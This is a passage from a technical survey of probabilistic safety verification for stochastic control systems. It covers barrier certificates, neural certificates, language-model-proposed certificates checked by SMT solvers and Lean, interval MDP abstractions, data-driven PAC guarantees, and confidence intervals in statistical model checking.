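| Linear system of fourth order | 4 | Brownian motion | 3 time units | 0.01 | 1,308 s |

The bound can be much tighter if the solver minimises it instead of stopping at any function that meets the conditions. For the oscillator, the first acceptable certificate gave a bound of 0.98, and minimising lowered it to 0.12 in about the same time.

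On deterministic systems the tool can stop at the first valid certificate, which makes it much faster. It took 1.3 seconds in four dimensions, 17 in six and 172 in eight. FOSSIL, a tool that trains neural networks, took 27.5, 11.6 and 21.3 seconds on the same three systems. Wooding and colleagues attribute their tool's slowdown to the growing number of multipliers.

Mazouz and colleagues used sum-of-squares programming to find a separate polynomial for each time step. Over ten steps, they bounded the failure probability of a four-dimensional car model by 0.13 after 802 seconds, and that of a four-dimensional quadrotor model near a moving obstacle by 0.05 after 743 seconds. A single polynomial of degree 6 for all ten steps took about as long and gave bounds of 0.88 and 0.79. To make the car model polynomial, they replaced the cosine of the car's heading $\theta$ with $1-\theta^2/2$. At the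 largest heading they allow, 1.5 radians, the cosine is 0.07 but the polynomial is −0.125, so the modelled car moves backwards when a real one would move forwards.

The Van der Pol oscillator shows why such results need checking. In both papers, it can start anywhere in the square $[-5,5]^2$, which lies inside a larger square $[-7,7]^2$. The published equations move the state (5, 5) out of the larger square in one step, to about (5.5, −7.5). PRoTECT's theorem assumes that the state never leaves this region, so its bound of 0.12 doesn't cover such a run. Mazouz and colleagues report that the oscillator stays safe for 15 steps with probability 0.99. If the larger square is the safe set, this cannot be true for the system they describe. The mistake may only be in the description, but a reader cannot tell without checking the certificate against the equations the program used.

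### Rounding errors and how to repair them

Semidefinite programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, and they tend to return solutions at the edge of what the conditions allow, because the bound is smallest there. In the example, the best $\beta$ is exactly 0.00036. If a solver returns 0.000359999, the expression that should be non-negative equals $-10^{-9}$ at $x^2=0.008$, so it is not a sum of squares and the certificate is invalid.

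An error of $10^{-9}$ in $\beta$ hardly changes a bound over ten steps, but over a million steps it changes the bound by 0.001, which matters if the permitted failure probability is 0.0001. As in linear programming, a large tolerance can also hide much bigger errors.

We can repair this by accepting a slightly weaker bound and checking the certificate exactly. If we raise $\beta$ to 0.00037, the expression becomes $0.9375\,(x^2-0.008)^2+0.00001$, which leaves room for rounding. The bound for ten steps rises from 0.0052 to 0.0053. In general, a program rounds the coefficients of $B$ and the entries of $Q$ to fractions, then adjusts $Q$ so that $z^{\top}Qz$ equals the required polynomial exactly. It then tests in exact arithmetic whether $Q$ is still positive semidefinite. This works if $Q$ had enough slack before rounding. If it had none, the adjusted matrix may fail the test even though a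 valid certificate exists nearby.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked seven certificates meant to prove that deterministic systems are stable. The certificates came from an existing tool that relies on numerical sum-of-squares checks, and four of them failed under the exact conditions.

### Proposing and refuting

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* separates the search from the proof. A learner looks for a function that satisfies the conditions at a finite list of states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the function violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its list and tries again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the function is a certificate.

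Suppose the learner proposes $B(x)=x^2$ with $\beta=0$ for the example system. The verifier looks for a safe state where $0.25x^2+0.01>x^2$ and finds $x=0$. The learner raises $\beta$ to 0.01. No safe state satisfies $0.25x^2+0.01>x^2+0.01$, so the verifier accepts.

The verifier is often an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers has a solution. Here the formula describes a violation of the condition, so the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that the condition holds. Many solvers don't support sines and exponentials, which are harder to handle than polynomials. dReal does, but it may answer only that a slightly weakened version of the formula has a solution, which neither proves nor refutes the condition.

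Because the learner needs only examples, this method works for functions that semidefinite programming cannot handle, including neural networks. But it may never finish, because correcting the function for a new counterexample can make it fail elsewhere.

### Training a neural certificate and checking it with a grid

In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) train networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The training penalises every sampled state at which the network violates a condition. It estimates the expected next value by averaging the network's output over several simulated next states. Adding a penalty that pulls the bound towards the failure rate seen in simulation improved the lower bounds on safety by 47.5% on average. The training can be approximate because the guarantee depends only on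 the check that follows.

That check has to cover the states between the samples. Let $D(x)=\mathbb{E}[B(x')]-B(x)$ be the expected growth at $x$, and suppose that $D$ has the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which means that moving a distance $r$ changes it by at most $Lr$. If every state is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point, it is enough to show that

$$D(\tilde{x})\le -L\,\tau\quad\text{at every grid point }\tilde{x}.$$

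Then $D$ is at most 0 everywhere. For a system with a learned controller, Zhi and colleagues use $L=L_B\,(1+L_f\,(1+L_\pi))$, where $L_B$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. Larger constants require a finer grid or a certificate that falls faster.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose $L=3$ and each axis has length 1. With 100 cells per axis, every state on a single axis is within 0.005 of a cell's centre, so $D$ has to be at most −0.015 at that centre. A grid this fine has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, 10⁸ in four and 10¹⁶ in eight. At a million cells per second, the check takes 100 seconds in four dimensions and more than 300 years in eight. It needs even more cells to keep the same margin, because the distance from the centre of a cell to its corners also grows with the dimension.

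Each cell also requires a bound on an expected value, which has no simple formula for a neural network. Zhi and colleagues divide the range of the noise into small pieces and bound the network's output on each one. They use *interval bound propagation*, which computes the lowest and highest possible output of each neuron from those of the previous layer. This method is fast, but its bounds can be very loose because it treats related quantities as independent. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. *Linear bound propagation* keeps track of some of these relations by using linear functions of the input as bounds. Using smaller pieces also tightens the bounds but takes more time.

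The required margin limits what can be proved with a grid over an infinite horizon. If $B$ falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every safe state, it is a ranking function for the unsafe set, so the system is certain to fail and the only valid bound is 1. The main grid theorem of Zhi and colleagues requires a fall of $L\tau$ at every safe grid point, which practically rules out a useful infinite-horizon bound, although they report such bounds. Over a finite horizon, the allowance $\beta$ can offset the margin. Reach-avoid supermartingales also avoid the problem, since they don't have to fall inside the target.

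### Certificates for learned controllers

The reach-avoid supermartingales of the previous section come from work on neural controllers. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced the additive kind in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, both to check a given controller and to learn a new one. They check the certificate on a grid with Lipschitz bounds. One of their examples is a two-dimensional linear system with small, bounded noise that must reach a square around the origin. Cao and colleagues reran this example using a network with two hidden layers of four neurons. They proved a reach-avoid probability of 0.6 in 15 seconds but could not prove 0.8. With eight neurons per layer, they proved 0.8 in 31 seconds.

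A follow-up by the same group, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), learns separate controllers for the parts of a task. If every state in which one part can end is a permitted start for the next, the parts' success probabilities multiply, so ten parts that each succeed with probability 0.99 succeed together with probability at least 0.904. This helps with long tasks because each part needs a certificate only for its own region, but it does not reduce the number of dimensions.

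High probabilities are also difficult to prove. For a reach-avoid probability of 0.999999, a supermartingale has to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least a million outside the safe set. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore very large, so the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8.

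Zhi and colleagues tested controllers for four standard tasks with at most four state variables, including balancing a pole on a cart. They added uniform noise to what the controller observes. For the cart, they proved that the pole never falls if each observed value is wrong by at most 0.01. To prove this, they had to relax the barrier condition so that it compares states two steps apart. They found no such proof for errors of up to 0.03, because the controller can then fail, as it did in 207 simulated runs.

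When a proof of perfect safety failed, certificates were trained to give a lower bound on the probability of safety. Finding this bound took between 280 and 2,319 seconds on a workstation with a graphics card. The reported bounds are averages over 10,000 random starting states, so a particular state may be less safe than the average.

### Polynomials and networks on the same problems

Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of search on four two-dimensional systems. They set thresholds for the reach-avoid probability and allowed the neural search ten rounds. The table gives the highest threshold that each method proved with the relaxed Bellman conditions from the previous section, either with a discount or with a second function:

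| System | Noise | Polynomial, by semidefinite programming | Neural network, by counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow nonlinear system | uniform | 0.65 in about 18 s, degree 16 | none found |
| Predators and prey | uniform | 0.90 in 5 to 6 s, degree 12 | none found |
| Linear system of Žikelić and colleagues | triangular | 0.80 in under 1 s, degree 4 | 0.80 in 22 to 65 s |
| Controlled system with a sine | uniform | not applicable | 0.60 in 47 to 183 s |

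Semidefinite programming was faster and more reliable wherever it applied. Only the neural search could handle the sine, but its running time varied unpredictably with the network's size and the condition chosen. Cao and colleagues could not say which settings would have made it work on the first two systems. They also note that larger networks are fairly easy to train, but all existing methods for verifying them scale badly. Verification is therefore the bottleneck in higher dimensions, and a better learner alone would not remove it.

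### Language models as the source of certificates

A language model can also be the learner. It writes a formula for the certificate, and a separate program checks it. Because of this check, the language model doesn't have to be reliable, just as the solver that produces a certificate for a finite model doesn't.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 deterministic systems with one to eight dimensions, 68 of which also need a controller. Its program shows a language model a solved problem with similar features and asks for a certificate. The program tests the certificate at 5,000 sampled states and, if it finds no violation, passes the certificate to an SMT solver. If either check fails, the model gets the violated conditions and can try again. Two models that have since been replaced by newer ones were tested. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems this way, compared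 with 41 from a single prompt without examples or feedback, and ChatGPT-4o solved 46, compared with 17.

Many of the certificates are simple enough to check by hand. A model of an electric motor, for example, has the equations $x_1'=-0.01\,x_2$ and $x_2'=0.01\,x_1$, and Claude's program generated the certificate $x_1^2+x_2^2-0.5$. This function must be at most 0 on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and it must never increase from one step to the next. The sum of squares is at most 0.4625 on the initial set and at least 0.5625 on the unsafe set, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds because each step divides the sum by 10,000.

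The ten unsolved problems include complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. The model found no suitable function for some of the ten, and for others it proposed a candidate but the SMT solver ran out of time. Taheri and colleagues also sometimes replace such terms with polynomial approximations, in which case the solver's answer applies to a slightly different system.

*LLM2Cert* removes these approximations by adding Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. If the SMT solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model tries to write a Lean proof of it and corrects the proof using Lean's error messages. In a two-dimensional example with the certificate $1-x_1^2-x_2^2$, the solvers proved three of the four conditions but not the one involving a cosine. That condition says that the certificate's rate of change is positive on the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$. The rate of change is

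$$2\left(\frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2}+\frac{x_2^2}{1+x_2^2}\right)-\frac{7-x_1^2}{5}\,x_1x_2+\frac{2\,(1+\cos x_1)}{5}\,x_2^2 .$$

On the circle, the first term is at least $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$. The second is at least −0.7 because $|x_1x_2|\le 1/2$. The last is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at this proof.

Cao, Song and colleagues tested the system on 105 deterministic safety and stability problems and verified 81. The system verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. They then compared the two checkers by running both on the 81 successful certificates. For the 41 polynomial systems, the solvers verified every certificate in an average of 1.65 seconds, while Lean verified 30 and took over eight minutes for each. For the 40 other systems, Lean verified 34 and the solvers verified 18.

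Both benchmarks contain only deterministic systems, so none of these certificates bounds a failure probability. Noise would add an expected value to one of the conditions. If the system is polynomial and the averages of the noise's powers are known, this expected value is also a polynomial, and the same checkers could handle it. For a neural certificate or a system with sines, the expected value is usually an integral with no simple formula, which would first need to be bounded.

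## What can be guaranteed when transition probabilities are known only within intervals?

The bounds so far depend on exact numbers, such as a probability of 0.08 that a job degrades or noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but engineers usually estimate such numbers from limited data. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) separates randomness in the system from lack of knowledge about it. We can learn whether a coin is fair by tossing it more, but each toss of a fair coin is still random. An *interval MDP* represents both kinds of uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. A bound computed from it holds for all probabilities within those limits.

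### Choosing the worst probabilities

For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of all distributions over next states that respect the limits and add up to 1. Imagine an opponent, known as *nature*, who picks one of these distributions at every step. The worst-case failure probability then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$x_s=\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_t p(t)\,x_t .$$

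If an engineer chooses the actions to avoid failure, the first maximum becomes a minimum, while nature still maximises. *Robust value iteration* applies the right-hand side repeatedly, as ordinary value iteration does. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), both PRISM and Storm implement it.

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a greedy procedure finds it quickly:

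1. Give every next state its lower limit.
2. Sort the next states by their values, highest first.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state to its upper limit before moving on to the next.

This is optimal because moving probability from a state with a lower value to one with a higher value never reduces the average.

Suppose that in the job example we know the probabilities for working fast only within intervals. The lower limits add up to 0.94, so nature has 0.06 left to hand out:

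| Next state | Value | Permitted interval | Lower limit | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed | 1 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| degraded | 0.4 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| done | 0 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

The worst-case failure probability from "working" is therefore 0.03 + 0.10 · 0.4 = 0.07, compared with 0.052 with the exact probabilities. The worst policy is still to work fast and push on. With the most favourable probabilities, the same policy fails with probability 0.01 + 0.06 · 0.4 = 0.034, so its true failure probability is between 0.034 and 0.07.

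Harmful transitions cannot always all reach their upper limits, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If "done" had a probability of at least 0.90, only 0.03 would remain to distribute after every transition received its lower limit. "Failed" would still get a total of 0.03, but "degraded" would get only 0.07, and the worst-case probability of failure would be 0.058.

The fixed point rule for certificates still applies, because each distribution that nature can pick acts like an additional action. Applying the robust operator once is enough to check the figure of 0.07.

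### When several probabilities share a cause

The robust Bellman equation allows transition probabilities to vary independently for each state and action, and to change on every visit. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, keeps the computation tractable. But Parker points out that unknown probabilities often depend on a shared parameter, such as the ocean current around an underwater vehicle.

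Suppose a mission has two legs and fails only if there is a gust on the first leg and none on the second. The probability of a gust is the same on both legs, but we know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it is $q$, the mission fails with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. An interval MDP lets the probability differ between legs, so it can be 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, which gives a failure probability of 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. This bound is sound, because the interval MDP also includes every case where the two probabilities are equal, but it is 44% too high.

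### Turning a continuous system into an interval MDP

Interval MDPs also provide an alternative to barrier certificates for continuous systems, called *finite abstraction*. It has four steps:

1. Cut the safe set into finitely many cells, and treat the unsafe set as one more state.
2. For each action and each pair of cells, find the lowest and highest probability of moving from a state in the first cell to the second cell in one step.
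3. Solve the resulting interval MDP for the chosen horizon.
4. Use the value of each cell as an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in that cell.

The last step is valid because the true probabilities from any state in a cell lie within that cell's intervals, so they are among nature's possible choices. The worst case over those choices is therefore at least as high as the true failure probability.

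Laurenti and Lahijanian use the example $x'=x+w$, where $w$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The system is safe while $|x|\le1$. With cells of width 0.1, the probability of moving from the cell between 0 and 0.1 to the next cell on the right is 0.136 from the left edge and 0.341 from the right edge, so the interval is [0.136, 0.341]. By symmetry, the interval for moving to the next cell on the left is the same.

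This step loses some information. From a state near the right edge of the cell, a long move to the right is more likely and a long move to the left is less likely. The intervals do not record this trade-off, so nature can make long moves likely in both directions. In the interval MDP, the probability of landing beyond the neighbouring cells on either side can be as high as 0.317, although it is at most 0.182 from any actual state in the cell. Smaller cells reduce the problem because their states are more alike.

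An older method builds an ordinary Markov chain from one representative state per cell. The analyst must then add an allowance for the differences between states in the same cell. This allowance generally grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the resulting bound is usually looser than with intervals.

### Abstraction compared with barrier certificates

Since both methods approximate the same recursion for the exact failure probabilities, Laurenti and Lahijanian can compare them directly. They use the system above, with a start anywhere in $|x|\le0.25$ and a horizon of 10 steps. The table converts their lower bounds on safety into upper bounds on failure:

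| Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.999 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.173 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 0.162 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 0.161 |
| Neural barrier, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.198 |
| Interval abstraction, 20 cells | 0.249 |
| Interval abstraction, 100 cells | 0.025 |
| True failure probability | 0.0116 |

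Polynomials of the first two degrees can prove better bounds than those the solver found. The function $B(x)=x^2$ is at most 0.0625 on the initial set and grows by exactly 0.01 per step on average, so it proves a bound of 0.0625 + 10 · 0.01 = 0.1625, but the solver evidently did not find it. Still, raising the degree from 12 to 16 made no difference, and even the best barrier bound is about 14 times the true value. A barrier bound increases at every step by the largest growth anywhere in the safe set, whereas the abstraction computes a new value for each cell at each step.

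Smaller cells bring the abstraction's bound as close to the exact probability as the analyst likes, which standard barrier certificates cannot guarantee. But the abstraction grows quickly as the cells shrink, whereas a polynomial barrier needs no grid. Laurenti and Lahijanian estimate that halving the error requires cells half as wide, which means $2^n$ times as many cells in $n$ dimensions. The number of transitions can be as large as the square of the number of cells.

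Abstraction is also more convenient for designing a controller that chooses from a finite list of actions, because the program only has to pick the best action in each cell, whereas searching for a barrier and a controller together is generally a non-convex problem.

It is also possible to tighten an abstraction without making the cells smaller. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, cut the range of the noise into pieces with known probabilities. For each cell $s$, action $a$ and piece $c$, they compute the set $q(s,a,c)$ of cells that the system might reach. Nature can pick the worst cell in each set but can't change the probabilities of the pieces. For failure probabilities, the inner maximum in the robust Bellman equation becomes

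$$\sum_c \Pr(c)\max_{t\in q(s,a,c)}x_t .$$

The bounds from this *set-valued MDP* are provably never looser than those from an interval MDP built from the same cells and noise pieces. For a model of the temperatures in four rooms, with 20,737 states, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds fell from 0.150 to 0.021, while the solving time rose from 1.1 to 6.8 minutes. For a three-dimensional vehicle model with 27,001 states, the average guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.479 to 0.707. In simulation, the controllers from both types of MDP succeeded about 90% of the time, well above either guarantee.

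### Intervals from recorded data

If the equations of motion are unknown, an analyst can estimate the intervals from recorded transitions. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, assume only that the noise in each coordinate is independent and that the analyst knows a limit on how quickly the next state changes with the present state and action.

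A recorded transition shows where one state went. The known limit gives a box around the observed next state that contains every point the other states in the cell could have reached under the same noise. For each target region, the program counts the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it. The first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the second gives an upper bound. Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals then widen the interval between these bounds to allow for sampling error.

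All the limits must hold at the same time. One test system, a robot with four state variables, 810,000 cells and nine actions, needs nearly two billion limits. For an overall confidence of 0.95, each limit may fail with a probability of only about 3 · 10⁻¹¹. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. By a standard inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.05 takes about 600 samples at a one-sided confidence of 0.95, and about 4,900 at the stricter level.

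Storing the limits is a bigger problem. A flat interval MDP has an interval for every pair of cells. Since the noise is independent across coordinates, Nazeri and colleagues store separate intervals for each coordinate of the next state and multiply the probabilities. For the robot, this reduced the memory from 80 GB to 3.4 GB. Having fewer limits also leaves more room for error in each, which makes the intervals narrower. The table shows the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal, which for the unicycle also means avoiding an obstacle:

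| Samples per cell and action | Unicycle (3 dimensions), flat | Unicycle, by coordinate | Robot (4 dimensions), by coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 | 0.502 |
| 5,000 | 0.563 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 0.868 |

The flat version ran out of memory on the robot example. With 25,000 samples for every cell and action, this example needs about 180 billion transitions, which a simulator can produce but a physical robot could not. The confidence statement covers all policies at once, so an analyst can use the same data to choose the policy without invalidating it.

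When the intervals come from data, the boxes can be so enlarged that none fits inside a target region, and then the lower limit is 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as the reason for the zeros in such models. The upper limits are never 0, because a finite sample cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The worst-case choice of probabilities within the intervals can therefore always give the unsafe set some probability, and over an infinite horizon the model is then certain to fail. Nazeri and colleagues provide a test that identifies in advance the requirements that cannot be met for this reason.

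### A statement with two probabilities

A barrier certificate can also use data in place of a known noise distribution. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that the equations of motion are known and that independent samples of the noise are available. Their results have the form "with confidence $1-\delta$, the failure probability within $k$ steps is at most $p$", or in symbols

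$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\Big(\text{certificate issued}\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{run}}(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps})\le p\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is taken over the future noise acting on the system, and the outer one over the samples the analyst collected. With $\delta=0.001$, if 1,000 teams each collected their own samples, we would expect at most one to issue a false certificate.

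The overall chance that a team issues a certificate and its system then fails can be as high as $\delta+p$, so a very small $p$ is of little use without a small $\delta$. If $p$ is one in a million but $\delta$ is 0.001, that chance may still be about 0.001.

How often the method issues a certificate also matters, because data sets that yield none count as successes in the formula. If only one data set in 500 led to a certificate, half of all certificates could be false even with $\delta=0.001$.

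### How many samples a certificate needs

The first method of Wu and colleagues looks for a function $h$ that is at most 0 outside the safe set. For every safe state $x$ and every noise sample $d_j$, it must satisfy

$$h(f(x,d_j))\ \ge\ \gamma\,h(x),\qquad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

Under the sampled noise, a system in the region where $h>0$ stays in that region. New noise values may violate the condition, but this is unlikely if there are many samples and few unknown coefficients. When $h$ is linear in its $m$ coefficients, at most $m$ of the samples determine the solution. A new sample therefore violates the condition with an average probability of at most $m/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of samples. To keep the probability of a violation below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

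$$M\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+m\Big).$$

A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, the formula gives 4,382 samples. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million increases this to only 5,764, but reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold requires ten times as many samples. A more general formula, which doesn't require $h$ to be linear in its coefficients, gives about 66,000 samples for the same values and covers only a single step from a fixed state.

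The guarantee for the linear case covers every state in the region, so it applies again at each step, and the system stays in the region for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the failure probability is at most 0.049 over five steps, but the bound rises to 0.63 over 100 steps. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps would require more than four million samples. Each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation, which already took over seven minutes for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

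The method can also fail altogether because it treats a rare extreme sample like any other. In a model of a jet engine with strong noise, it found no region, even with $\varepsilon=0.99$. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which requires the barrier condition to hold only on average over the samples, plus a margin for sampling error. For the engine, the permitted growth per step was 0.0479, compared with 0.0379 when the noise distribution was known. The difference is exactly the margin of 0.01. A margin that small requires many samples. In their first example, which has weaker noise, the formula gives more than 20 million.

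The averaging method's guarantee covers only one step, because its confidence of 0.999 applies to each fixed state separately. The samples may be misleading at another state that the system visits later. Wu and colleagues warn that several earlier papers make a related mistake by applying an inequality for functions fixed in advance to a function that the program chose after seeing the data. A function chosen because it does well on the samples tends to do worse on new noise, and a valid proof has to allow for this.

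One of the test systems has six dimensions, more than any example with known noise in the previous section. The first method certified a region covering 97% of this system's safe set in under two minutes, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for five steps is only 0.59.

### When the noise changes

These confidence statements assume that future noise comes from the same distribution as the samples. *Distributionally robust* methods relax this assumption by requiring the bound to hold for every distribution in an *ambiguity set* around the data. The intervals of an interval MDP define one such set. Another common set contains all distributions within a given *Wasserstein distance* of the observed one. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Nazeri and colleagues list earlier work that uses Wasserstein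 sets to build abstractions of nonlinear systems.

A barrier certificate can allow for such a set by increasing $\beta$. Take the earlier system $x'=0.5x+w$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and cap the function $x^2$ at 1. Changing $w$ by some amount changes the capped function by at most twice that amount. For any noise distribution within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the original, the expected growth per step is therefore at most $0.01+2r$, and the bound for 10 steps is

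$$0.04+10\,(0.01+2r)=0.14+20\,r .$$

For $r=0.001$ the bound rises from 0.14 to 0.16, and for $r=0.01$ it rises to 0.34. The bound also holds if the distribution changes from step to step, as long as it always stays within distance $r$.

A change of regime can be much larger than this. Suppose all the samples come from calm weather, and a storm triples the standard deviation to 0.3. The true failure probability over 10 steps then rises from below 10⁻¹⁵ to about 0.03. The Wasserstein distance between the calm and storm distributions is about 0.16, and with $r=0.16$ the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. More calm-weather samples would only narrow the intervals around probabilities that no longer apply, making the analyst more confident in a bound that is false during a storm.

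An analyst who knows about storms can collect samples with and without them and model the weather as a nondeterministic choice. The bound must then hold for any sequence of weather changes, including none. This works only if the analyst has anticipated storms and has data from them, because samples from one weather regime cannot bound the failure probability in another without an assumption about how much the two can differ.

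## What can be concluded from simulated runs alone?

In statistical model checking, a program simulates the model many times, marks each run as failed or not, and computes a confidence interval for the failure probability. It stores only the current state of one run at a time, so it can handle models with billions of states. The number of runs depends on the required precision and confidence, not on the size of the model. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the number of respondents, not the country's population.

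The simplest case is a Markov chain with a finite horizon. Every run then ends with a clear answer, and the runs are independent.

### How many runs an interval needs

If $k$ out of $n$ runs fail, the natural estimate of the failure probability $p$ is $\hat p=k/n$. Okamoto proved in 1959 that this estimate is rarely far off:

$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep the right side at or below $\delta$, we need

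$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a precision of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a confidence of 0.95 ($\delta=0.05$), the formula gives 18,445 runs. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller less than triples the number of runs, but making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies it by 100. Many papers call this formula Hoeffding's inequality, after a later and more general result.

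The *Clopper–Pearson interval* of 1934 needs fewer runs because it uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. Its upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is $\delta/2$. Its lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more failures have that same probability. According to Budde and colleagues, 9,701 runs are enough for the same precision and confidence, even in the worst case, when half the runs fail. The advantage is larger when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval goes from 0.0048 to 0.0183, while Okamoto's goes from 0 to 0.053.

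### When no run fails

If the failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 0.05 when $n$ is about $\ln(20)/p$, or roughly $3/p$. We therefore need about three million runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, and 6.9 million to claim it with 99.9% confidence. Okamoto's formula with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ would require 1.8 trillion runs at 95% confidence, because it also covers events that are not rare, whose observed frequency varies more from sample to sample.

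*SMC-ES* (2026) describes a method for designing controllers automatically, and the method relies on this type of guarantee. Its verification algorithm either returns counterexamples or establishes, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

A system can meet the limit and still fail this test. If the true failure probability is one in two million, three million runs will include at least one failure 78% of the time. Even at one in ten million, this happens 26% of the time. After a failure, an analyst can't discard the data and repeat the test until a batch of three million runs has no failures, since a bad system would eventually pass too. An analyst who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

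### Intervals that miss too often

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the *Wald* or normal interval. For 95% confidence it is

$$\hat p\ \pm\ 1.96\,\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The normal-approximation confidence interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare failures. Suppose the failure probability is 0.001 and we simulate 500 runs. There is a 61% chance that none of them fails. The estimate is then 0 and the interval has a width of 0, so it excludes the true value. As a result, the 95% interval contains the true value only 39% of the time. Budde and colleagues measured the same figure on a similar model, where a rare outcome carries a large reward.

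Another problem arises when users choose the width of the interval and the program simulates until the interval is that narrow. The *Chow–Robbins* method does this, computing a new interval after every run. But the width depends on the estimate. When failures are rare, a stretch that happens to contain few of them lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, so the program tends to stop when the estimate is too low. Clopper–Pearson intervals also lose their guarantee when used this way.

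Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the main tools in 2024. Only the entries in bold have a proof of soundness:

| Tool | User sets the number of runs | User sets the width |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | **Okamoto** | – |
| COSMOS | **Clopper–Pearson** | Chow–Robbins |
| FIG | Wilson, uncorrected | sequential Student's t |
| HYPEG | – | sequential Student's t |
| MODES (earlier version) | **Okamoto** | Chen |
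| MultiVeSta | – | Chow–Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | **Okamoto** | **Okamoto** |
| PRISM | Student's t | sequential Student's t |
| SBIP | normal | **Okamoto** |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | **Clopper–Pearson** | sequential Clopper–Pearson |

Chen's method seems to work in practice, but nobody has proved it sound in general. Wilson's interval guarantees its confidence level only on average over all possible values of $p$, so for a particular system it can miss the true value too often. A correction to the formula helps. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists the corrected version as sound, but Budde and colleagues, who include all three, report that it still misses too often at high confidence levels and for probabilities close to 0 or 1, both of which safety claims usually involve.

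They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the user sets the width of the interval, the program should compute the number of runs in advance from the worst case. It can often reduce the number of runs by using part of $\delta$ for a rough first estimate and the rest for a second stage whose size depends on that estimate. The newest version of their tool, MODES, uses Clopper–Pearson by default.

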